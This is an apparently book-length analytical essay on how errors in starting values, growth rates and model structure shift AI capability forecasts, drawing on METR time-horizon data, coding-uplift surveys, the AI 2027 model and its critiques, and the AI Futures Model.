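The weakest step is fitting the smooth curve, because someone has to decide how much of each wiggle is natural fluctuation and how much is a response to emissions. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, avoided this step by using models that scientists had run many times from slightly different starting states. Differences between runs of the same model could then only be internal variability. The original method worked well for global averages but could be wrong by up to 50% for some regions.

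AI forecasters can use this split more readily than the other methods, because it needs neither a long record nor a second history. They need only run several models under several sets of assumptions. Suppose two models give these dates for the same milestone:

| | High investment | Low investment |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2029 | 2031 |
| Model B | 2033 | 2039 |

The four dates have a variance of 14. The difference between the models' averages, 2030 and 2036, accounts for 9 of the 14, or 64%. The difference between the averages for the two investment levels, 2031 and 2035, accounts for 4, or 29%. The remaining 7% arises because low investment delays the date more in model B than in model A. In this invented case, learning which model is right would reduce the uncertainty more than learning the level of investment.

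The result depends on which models and scenarios the forecaster includes. Adding a scenario in which governments halt the largest training runs would raise the share of uncertainty attributed to scenarios, even if knowledge about AI had not changed. As with other ensembles, the spread does not include errors that all the models share. The models must also forecast the same milestone, or a difference in definitions will look like model uncertainty.

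The order in which the shares of uncertainty change in climate forecasts may not carry over to AI either. Emissions scenarios take decades to produce very different temperatures because greenhouse gases build up slowly. A ban on large training runs or a cut in chip exports could affect AI development within months, so scenario uncertainty might be large from the start.

Internal variability, the part most relevant to the intrinsic limit, is the hardest to estimate. The example above has none, because each model gives a single date for each level of investment. A forecaster could add randomness to the models, but the resulting variability would only reflect the randomness they assumed. They could instead measure how far past AI progress has departed from a smooth trend, as Hawkins and Sutton did with their climate runs. In AI data, however, those departures also include benchmark errors and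 the effects of past changes in investment, and there is no set of repeated runs with which to separate them.

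## How much error comes from not knowing the present state of AI?

Forecasters have only rough measurements of what today's AI systems can do. If they extend an exponential trend, the resulting initial-condition error shifts the predicted date by the same number of months, no matter how far away the target is. This error matters more when the quantity they track has barely begun to grow, and it matters most when it also distorts their estimate of the growth rate.

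### How far a wrong starting value moves the date

Suppose a quantity stands at x today and doubles every T months. It reaches a target X after

T × log₂(X/x) months.

A forecaster who overestimates the present value by a factor k uses kx in place of x. Since log₂(X/kx) equals log₂(X/x) − log₂ k, the predicted date is too early by

T × log₂ k months.

The result does not depend on the target X. The table shows this for an AI system whose true time horizon is 6 hours but which a forecaster estimates at 12 hours, with a doubling time of seven months.

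| Target time horizon | True wait in months | Predicted wait in months | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a month of work) | 33.6 | 26.6 | 7 |
| 2,000 hours (a year of work) | 58.7 | 51.7 | 7 |
| 20,000 hours (ten years of work) | 81.9 | 74.9 | 7 |

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, estimates time horizons by giving the same software tasks to AI systems and to skilled people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every 207 days, or roughly seven months, since 2019. At that rate, a tenfold measurement error amounts to 3.3 doublings, or a little under two years. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also estimates that a tenfold error would change arrival times by only around two years. The effect is smaller if growth is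 faster. With horizons doubling every 131 days, a more recent estimate, the same error would change arrival times by 14 months.

In the table's example the error in hours does grow, from 6 hours now to 12 hours seven months later, but the horizon grows just as fast, so the forecaster's figure is always twice the true one. An exponential trend therefore has no lead time at which a wrong starting value makes the forecast worthless, as it eventually does in a chaotic system. (A trend that bends can enlarge or shrink the error, which is a question about the model's structure.)

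### When the quantity has barely begun to grow

The AI Futures Project's coding uplift forecast tracks the excess of uplift over 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. The wait for an Automated Coder is

T × log₂((target uplift − 1)/(present uplift − 1)) months.

The table keeps the doubling time at five months and the target at 20, and varies only the present uplift.

| Present uplift | Excess over 1 | Months to Automated Coder |
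|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 0.04 | 44 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 33 |
| 1.55 | 0.55 | 26 |
| 2 | 1 | 21 |
| 4 | 3 | 13 |

The highest uplift in the table is less than four times the lowest, but its excess over 1 is 75 times as large. That difference is more than six doublings, which shifts the forecast date by 31 months. When uplift is near 1, even tiny differences matter a great deal. Going from 1.04 to 1.08 brings the date forward by five months, as much as going from 2 to 3. An experiment that measured an uplift of 1.04 to within 0.05 would give a company most of the information it needs to decide whether to buy coding tools, but it would barely narrow this forecast.

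### Where the estimates of coding uplift come from

The figure of 1.04 comes from an experiment that METR (2026) began in August 2025 with 57 experienced open-source developers and more than 800 of their own tasks. METR decided at random whether a developer could use AI on each task, and compared the times. The 47 newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time with AI, an uplift of 1/0.96, or 1.04. The ten who had taken part in an earlier experiment took 18% less, an uplift of about 1.2.

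Both confidence intervals include a 9% slowdown, so they also include no effect. With an uplift of exactly 1, the formula gives no date, because the excess over 1 is zero and never grows.

METR considers the results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helped most.

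It also did not measure uplift among engineers at leading AI companies, which is what the forecast needs. If the excess doubles every five months, a figure from late 2025 was out of date by spring. The AI Futures Project forecaster who chose an uplift of 2 treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound.

The figure of 4 comes from an April 2026 survey of staff at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, about its Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes the usual reading of it in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it worded the question, and "productivity uplift" can mean several things. It might mean that employees would need four times as long to repeat last week's work without AI, or that the company gains as much from AI as it would from staff who worked four times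 faster. The first does not necessarily imply the second, because some of that work may have been worth doing only because AI made it quick to do. For the second meaning, the post's best guess was about 1.55 for technical work as a whole and 1.75 for research engineering alone.

The post's author tentatively estimated that a true fourfold speed-up would cut the median wait for an Automated Coder from 4 years to 1.3, a reduction of 32 months. In the three-number model, raising the speed-up from 1.55 to 4 shortens the wait by only 12 months. The author's estimate changes more because the author would also conclude that AI was much closer to the milestone in other respects, while the three-number model measures closeness only by the speed-up. The error caused by a wrong starting value therefore depends on the model that uses it.

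Present uplift plays a modest role in a larger model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, one of which is the share of AI research tasks that AI could already do in January 2026. Its author put the share between a quarter and a half. The model assumes that people spend all their time on the remaining tasks, so automating a share f multiplies their speed by 1/(1 − f), an uplift of between 1.33 and 2. Varying the share within that range had little effect on the date. The date depended most on how fast automation rises as AI improves and how fast further software improvements become harder to find. But the range excluded uplifts of 1.04 and 4, so the result shows only that the starting value matters little to someone who already accepts a fairly narrow estimate of it.

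### How well time horizons are measured

Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, but the margins of error are still wide. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is 11 times the lower, a difference of two years of progress if horizons double every seven months. The note's author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, a difference of about six months of progress at the same rate.

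Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. METR (2026), in a March note on modelling assumptions, explains that about 230 tasks have to cover work that takes humans anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours, and that the choice of tasks often changes the estimate by a factor of two in either direction. The human times are also uncertain. When METR staff or outside experts estimated how long a task would take, about 80% of their estimates fell within a factor of four of the actual time.

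The March note also gives results for Claude Opus 4.6, then the best performer, under other methods of analysis. The last column of the table converts each change into months, again with a seven-month doubling time.

| Analysis | Time horizon | Delay to every forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min | None |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h | 3 months |
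| Correct for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min | 5 months |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min | 5 months |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5 h 20 min | 8 months |

The second row looks paradoxical because extra successes lower the model's score. METR fits the position and steepness of a curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. If those failures become successes, the curve steepens and reaches 50% at a shorter one.

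METR is very unsure about the correction for human times and can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. Even so, the largest delay in the table is eight months, which is small compared with the gaps of several years between published AI forecasts.

Newer systems are harder to measure. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page that METR updates, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR added this warning in May 2026, along with its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, and that estimate was still the latest in the series in October. A forecaster who relies on the series therefore has to extrapolate the time horizons of systems released after Mythos Preview, as well as those of future systems.

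A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also doesn't represent the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, estimating each task's difficulty from which systems solved it. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The date-shift formula is only approximate because it treats a given factor as the same amount of progress at any level. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially,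 but they see no reason why the pattern must continue for longer tasks.

A forecaster can make a bigger mistake by measuring the wrong kind of work. METR reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which AI operates a computer visually than for software tasks. If both double every seven months, AI reaches any given horizon on the visual tasks three to four years later. The horizon also depends on whose working time is used to measure task length. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code, and that AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. A one-hour horizon in contractor time could be as little as three minutes in maintainer time. Someone who confused the two would be wrong by 16 to 29 months, even if METR's measurements contained no error.

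### How much of the state is on public record

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the evidence available up to 12 August 2026 for 62 selected AI systems. It found an estimate of training compute for 43 systems and a METR time horizon for 26, but both for only seven. To predict time horizon from training compute, a forecaster needs both figures for the same system.

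The gaps differ between open and closed systems. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026. Companies decide what to disclose, so a forecaster can't assume that the systems with missing data resemble the seven.

The evidence also comes largely from METR's time horizon work, which produced 52 (73%) of the audit's 71 quantitative results, such as benchmark scores and field experiments. The 52 results would fit a 50% horizon and an 80% horizon for each of the 26 systems. METR warns that its 80% figures are not fully independent of its 50% figures, because both come from the same fitted curve. Costa points out that 52 results from one set of tasks are not 52 independent checks. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, all the results will be too high, and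 averaging them won't correct the error.

The audit covers a chosen sample and uses only public evidence. AI companies know their own training compute and have tested systems they haven't released, so their forecasters may know the present state of AI much better than outsiders do.

### When a wrong level becomes a wrong growth rate

Much of the error in measuring AI systems' time horizons is shared, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every system's score. An error that multiplies every system's horizon by the same number changes the level of the trend but not its growth rate. This is why Kwa and colleagues say they are more confident in the growth rate than in any one system's horizon.

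METR's next revision showed that not all of it is. In January 2026, METR replaced its 170 tasks with an updated set of 228 (METR, 2026). It also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had a smaller effect. The table gives the horizons, in minutes, for some of the systems METR measured under both setups.

| System | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
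| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimates for older systems fell and those for newer ones rose, so the trend became steeper. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and therefore measure a slightly different trend.

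Costa compared the two versions by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons of the seven systems in his sample that were measured on both. A slope of 1 would mean that the versions differed only by a constant factor. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so if one system's horizon is twice another's on the old tasks, it is about 2.3 times the other's on the new ones. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to METR's 131. This isn't independent confirmation, since both figures use METR's data, and the fit uses only seven systems.

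The change in growth rate matters much more than the change in level. Suppose a forecaster starts from Claude Opus 4.5 and predicts when AI will reach a horizon of 167 hours, about five doublings away. Raising the starting value from 289 to 320 minutes brings the date forward by 19 days. Cutting the doubling time from 165 days to 131 brings it forward by nearly six months. For a horizon of 2,000 hours, the first change still brings the date forward by 19 days, but the second brings it forward by almost ten months.

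The long tasks are the most likely source of further error. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others take. If those estimates are too high, the newest systems look better than they are, while the older ones are hardly affected because they fail nearly all such tasks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out about 29 months apart, and on the new tasks the horizon doubled about every 4.9 months between them. If GPT-5's true horizon were half the measured one and GPT-4's were right, the doubling time would be 5.8 months.

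The uplift forecast is exposed to the same problem, because Anthropic's surveys inform both the present value and the doubling time. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold and doubled about every two months. (The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend.) If staff had overstated the excess by the same factor in both surveys, the doubling time would still be right. But if 1.25 was accurate and the later figure should have been 1.75, the excess only tripled, and its doubling time was 4.4 months. Correcting 4 to 1.75 delays the Automated Coder by 10 months if the doubling time is held at five months, and by 15 months if the forecaster also takes the doubling time from the surveys.

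## How much does the choice of model change an AI forecast?

An error in the starting value shifts an exponential forecast by a fixed number of months, but an error in the growth rate makes the forecast less accurate the further ahead it reaches. Choosing the wrong type of curve can cause an error of any size, because curves that fit past data equally well can give dates decades apart.

### Errors in the growth rate

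A quantity that doubles every T months and needs n doublings to reach a target gets there in n × T months. If the forecaster's value of T is wrong by one month, the forecast date is wrong by n months.

The table uses the earlier example of an AI system with a time horizon of 6 hours and a true doubling time of seven months. One forecaster assumes a doubling time of six months. Another uses the correct doubling time but estimates the current horizon at 12 hours.

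| Target time horizon | Doublings needed | Error from the wrong doubling time | Error from the wrong starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 4.8 | 4.8 months | 7 months |
| 2,000 hours | 8.4 | 8.4 months | 7 months |
| 20,000 hours | 11.7 | 11.7 months | 7 months |

An error in the doubling time changes every predicted wait by the same proportion, so a doubling time that is one seventh too short makes the predicted wait for any target one seventh too short. A forecaster who knows that the doubling time is between five and eight months can therefore give a range of dates for reaching any target, but only if the doubling time stays constant.

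### The AI 2027 calculation

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. It came with a model for forecasting when a superhuman coder would arrive. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* describes a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. This is a somewhat higher bar than the one for an Automated Coder.

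The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolated the growth in METR's time horizons, at an 80% success rate, to the length needed for a superhuman coder. It started from 15 minutes, and the first doubling took 4.5 months. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, set that length at ten working years, or 20,000 hours. That is 80,000 times the starting value, which takes about 16.3 doublings to reach.

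If every doubling takes 4.5 months, 16.3 doublings take about 73 months. The authors also considered a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first n doublings then take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months,

which comes to about 37 months for 16.3 doublings. Forty months after the start, the constant doubling time gives a horizon of 119 hours, while the shrinking one gives about 240 working years. However many doublings one adds, the total never exceeds 45 months, so at 45 months the horizon becomes infinite.

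Lorenz's 1969 limit and the 14-day ceiling in the weather example come from the same kind of convergent sum. Because its terms shrink, the starting horizon has almost no effect on the forecast date, just as better data barely extended the weather forecast. The table shows the result for a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes, with the first doubling still taking 4.5 months.

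| Starting time horizon | Wait if the doubling time is constant | Wait if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |
| Difference | 161 months | 8 months |

The 45-month ceiling comes from the choice of curve, not from a discovery about AI. The next table shows how the ceiling and the forecast change with the percentage, for curves with the same starting horizon and first doubling.

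| Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings | Wait for a horizon of 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 20.9 months | 168 months |
| The same | 18.0 months | 73 months |
| 5% shorter | 16.7 months | 51 months |
| 10% shorter | 15.5 months | 37 months |
| 15% shorter | 14.3 months | 28 months |

After four doublings, the curve with a constant doubling time and the curve where each doubling is 10% shorter than the last are only two and a half months apart. Measured horizons are usually uncertain by a factor of two, which is about four months of progress at this pace. A forecaster could therefore watch the trend for well over a year without learning which curve it follows, even though the curves give dates for a superhuman coder that are three years apart.

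Raising the target widens the gap between the two curves' dates. The date moves later without limit on the constant curve but stays within 45 months on the 10% curve. A curve that levels off below the target never reaches it. The error from choosing the wrong curve shape therefore has no general bound, even for a forecaster who knows the present horizon and growth rate exactly.

Uncertainty about the doubling time can matter more than the shape of the curve. The forecast's 80% range for the first doubling was 2.5 to 9 months. If the doubling time stayed constant, reaching Lifland's target would take 41 to 147 months, a wider spread than the gap between his two curves.

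A model's flexibility also affects whether a wrong trend shape counts as structural model error or parameter error. A model with a constant doubling time has the wrong structure if doubling times are getting shorter. If the model instead has a parameter for the percentage by which each doubling time is shorter than the last, a wrong percentage is only a parameter error. Adding this parameter fixes one structural error but not others, because no percentage makes the trend level off.

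### The critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the *AI 2027* model. One objection was that the 10% figure was fixed, with no explanation or allowance for uncertainty, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model.

Another reader changed the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds and reran the full simulation. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The starting value affects the full simulation more than it affects the 10% curve, because the simulation also includes runs with other curves and draws many of its parameters at random. But an AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds could not do any useful work, so a forecast that peaks about a year later is not credible.

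The critique also includes two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, that fit METR's 11 data points about equally well. In one, each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last, and the time horizon becomes infinite before 2030. The other gives a horizon of a few months in 2030.

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, accepted that many curves fit the data, but thought they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more than their original 45% weight. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. They also argued that very long tasks mostly test skills that carry over between them, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should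 take less extra skill than going from one-year tasks to two-year tasks.

METR's scoring method weakens the argument from infinite horizons. It measures the share of tasks an AI completes, not whether the AI beats people, so even an AI that outperforms everyone has a finite horizon if its success keeps falling as tasks get longer. The argument about planning skills is plausible, but titotal pointed out that AI systems have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from than of short ones, which could make long tasks harder. Even if both arguments are right, they show only that growth must speed up at some point. The forecast date also depends on the assumptions that growth has already begun to speed up and that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last, which the arguments do not establish.

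Lifland and Kokotajlo defended publishing the model by arguing that the alternative was intuition alone, and that intuition with a model is better. They also corrected mistakes in how the model was built, which can evidently matter as much as the choice of curve. Fixing a bug in how the model calculated the speed-up from AI doing AI research delayed the median by nine months. Together with corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own, this moved Lifland's median for this method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

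The model's second method, which the authors preferred, started from the date when AI systems would match the best human score on a set of AI research tasks. It extended time horizons from there in much the same way as the first method, and then added further delays. Because both methods relied on much the same curve for time horizons, their agreement was weak evidence for that curve.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the *AI 2027* trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's time horizon was 111 times the one measured inside OpenAI and 114 times the one measured inside Google. Horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, were also too long, by factors of 33 and 41.

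The size of these gaps doesn't show that the curve has the wrong shape, because ordinary work inside a company is messier than METR's tasks and could have a shorter horizon at every date. The horizon's growth rate is better evidence, and Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the scenario or the extrapolations implied. But four months is a short period, and different curves can look similar over the first few doublings, as the earlier table shows.

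### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which simulates a feedback loop. Human programmers and AI systems write code, which researchers use to run experiments on an AI company's computers. The experiments lead to more efficient software. This efficiency and growth in the computing power used for training both raise effective compute, which makes the next AI systems better at writing code.

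The model divides progress into three stages:

- **Automating coding.** This stage ends with the Automated Coder.
- **Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill in choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace all of a company's human researchers.
- **AI improving AI.** AI systems now do all the research, and the model calculates how quickly they reach superintelligence. Progress accelerates if their research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

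The original version estimated when the Automated Coder would arrive from METR's time-horizon trend and a guess at the horizon an Automated Coder would need. It adjusted the trend for slower growth in chips and staff, AI's help with research, and the possibility that doublings become easier at longer horizons. Kokotajlo was unsure whether the required horizon was one month or 100 years.

That uncertainty would have mattered much less if each doubling took less time than the last. In the *AI 2027* calculation, raising the target from one working month (167 hours) to 100 working years adds 46 months if the doubling time is constant, but only 11 if each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before. The choice of curve therefore affects the forecast date directly and also affects how far other errors shift it.

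Changing only the shape of the growth curve has had very different effects in the group's two models. In the *AI 2027* model, with every other parameter at its median, switching from faster-than-exponential to exponential growth delayed the superhuman coder from January 2027 to September 2028. This gap is smaller than in the bare calculation, partly because the full model also speeds up progress as AI takes over research. In the new model, with Kokotajlo's parameters, the same kind of switch delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Kokotajlo then tried an exponential with the shorter doubling time of about four months seen in recent data, which removed most of the delay and gave a date of 2030.

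### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR found it extremely sensitive to one of them, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon become easier or harder. Changing this parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thought time horizon was too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value. In February 2026, Kwa published an eight-parameter model that doesn't use time horizon. Present uplift had little effect on the forecast date in that model.

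The smaller model took about 15 hours to build and write up. Its main equations are

dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

R = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

f = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = v × ln(CS/E).

S is the efficiency of AI software, C is computing power, and their product CS is effective compute. R is research output, L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks.

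The exponent β controls how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and software has become 100 times more efficient, research output must be ten times larger to keep software improving at the same percentage rate.

The exponents α and ζ determine how much research output grows with labour and computing power, respectively. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so when the automated share rises from 50% to 99%, 50 times as much human labour goes into each remaining task. But if α is 0.2, a value within Kwa's range, research output only slightly more than doubles. Labour has a limited effect in the model because researchers still need computing power for their experiments.

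The parameter v determines how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about a thousandfold increase in effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and a 240-millionfold increase if it is 4.2. In the model, software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold in early 2026, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that pace held, the thousandfold increase would take 2.7 years and the 240-millionfold increase 7.5 years. The full model adjusts these figures for AI's help with research, for ideas becoming harder to find and for slower growth in computing power after 2029.

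The median date for 99% automation of AI research was about 2032. Kwa judged the larger model's conclusions "fairly robust to simplifications" and concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

Kwa's simpler model is useful evidence that a forecast of advanced AI in the early 2030s doesn't depend on most of the larger model's detail, but the date could still depend on the shape of the curve. Kwa removed the parameter that had moved the date by 21 years and replaced the time-horizon trend with an S-shaped relation between effective compute and automation, which is also an assumption. The S-curve implies that the last tasks are automated at a steady pace. With 1/v in the middle of Kwa's range and effective compute growing 13-fold a year, automation takes 2.4 years to rise from 50% to 90% and another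 2.7 to reach 99%. If the last tenth of tasks needed twice as many doublings of effective compute as the S-curve implies, which no setting of the model's eight parameters allows, reaching 99% would take 2.7 years longer.

Kwa also based the small model on the large one, and both assume that research by people and AI improves software, with diminishing returns. Past data are of little use for testing the small model, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. Kwa's exception for cases where progress stalls includes some in which a model with a different structure would give a much later date.

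### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

A better reply to the worry about time horizons came in August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways for the AI Futures Model to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs:

- **Time horizon.** This is the original method, which extends the horizon to the length that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder requires.
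- **Coding uplift.** The forecaster estimates the present uplift and how fast it is growing. The model then works out when AI systems could do all the coding without people.
- **Revenue.** The forecaster extends the leading AI developer's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, to the level expected when an Automated Coder arrives.

Kokotajlo set the parameters for each of three methods separately, and they gave nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. The uplift forecast, which uses three numbers and leaves out most of the model, gave May 2028. Kokotajlo told readers of the AI Futures Project that the methods had reached their answers "independently", and their agreement made him slightly more confident.

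The methods draw on different data, namely METR's tests, surveys of Anthropic's staff, and company accounts. Any one of these can be wrong without the others being wrong, so the methods' agreement gives some protection against a badly chosen time-horizon curve, which had been the weakest part of the original model.

But each method estimates only the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. The same core model then converts that estimate into a date, using the same assumptions about chips, staff, research and diminishing returns. The table gives an invented example in which the three methods roughly agree.

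| Method | Increase in effective compute needed | Wait if it grows tenfold a year | Wait if it grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 300-fold | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Coding uplift | 500-fold | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| Revenue | 800-fold | 2.9 years | 4.2 years |

The three dates are within five months of each other in one column and about seven months in the other. If the core model assumes tenfold growth and actual growth is fivefold, all three dates are at least a year too early, and comparing them with each other would not reveal the error.

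The methods also rely on the same forecaster's judgment. Each requires a guess at the time horizon, uplift or company revenue when an Automated Coder arrives, and someone who expects it soon may guess low each time. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results before choosing parameters, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting the uplift parameters.

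Comparing forecasters is a partial check on this. The table shows their final forecasts for the Automated Coder, taken from the August update by Lifland and colleagues. Each forecaster had used their judgement to adjust the model's output.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
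| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people using the same model and the same public evidence gave medians more than two years apart, and their dates for a 90% chance differed by 40 years. Kokotajlo's three methods agreed much more closely than the three forecasters did, which suggests that much of the methods' agreement came from having one person choose the parameters.

### A surprise for the shared model

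Less than three months later, new evidence exposed a problem that the agreement had not revealed. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) inferred from this that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

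METR was uncertain about its estimate and would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If the true figure was near 1.3, there was less of a discrepancy to explain. But the modellers accepted that their model had probably been wrong, and looked for the cause in both its parameters and its structure without reaching a firm conclusion.

They also tried several other models. The table gives those models' dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder, so these dates aren't directly comparable with the August ones.

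| Model | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Software research uplift for each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on the share of its research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of labour uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

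These models' forecasts differ by about a year and a half, much less than the 21-year difference that changing one parameter could produce in Kwa's test. This is partly because the target is now close, so the curves have less time to separate. The models also use overlapping evidence, much of it from one company.

The earliest date came from filtering, which means discarding every simulation that doesn't match the new observation. This is a reasonable way to correct parameters if the model's structure is right. If the structure is wrong, the surviving runs may match November's figure for the wrong reason, as the growth number of 3.99865 did in the fish pond. Requiring the runs to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gave later dates, because it implied that AI's effect on progress was growing more slowly.

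### Allowances for faults nobody has found

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project adjust their model's results using their own judgment. In December 2025 Lifland moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. The AI Futures Project explains that this followed experience with the *AI 2027* model, which had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder when Lifland's own median was 2030. Lifland later thought 2030 looked more accurate, but made a smaller allowance for the new model because the group had tested it more thoroughly.

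Kokotajlo handled the same problem differently, keeping the median and widening the range in both directions. The widened forecast gave a 9% chance of drastic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything, would still not exist in 2050.

In August 2026 Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and Halstead lowered these to 60% and 80%. The reasons in the AI Futures Project update included unknown factors that Halstead expected to cause delay and the chance that AI systems' unreliable judgement would hold back automation.

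These cuts can be read as a probability that the model is badly wrong. Suppose the model is right except for a one-in-eight chance that an obstacle it omits delays the Automated Coder beyond 2035. The 70% then becomes 61% and the 90% becomes 79%, close to Halstead's figures.

Nobody can derive the one-in-eight figure from the model, just as the Freshman could not derive the right minimum probability for the casino's bets. Running the model with many parameter values doesn't produce the figure either, because every run uses the same model structure. A forecaster has to estimate it from judgement or from the track record of earlier models, and Lifland had only one earlier model to use.

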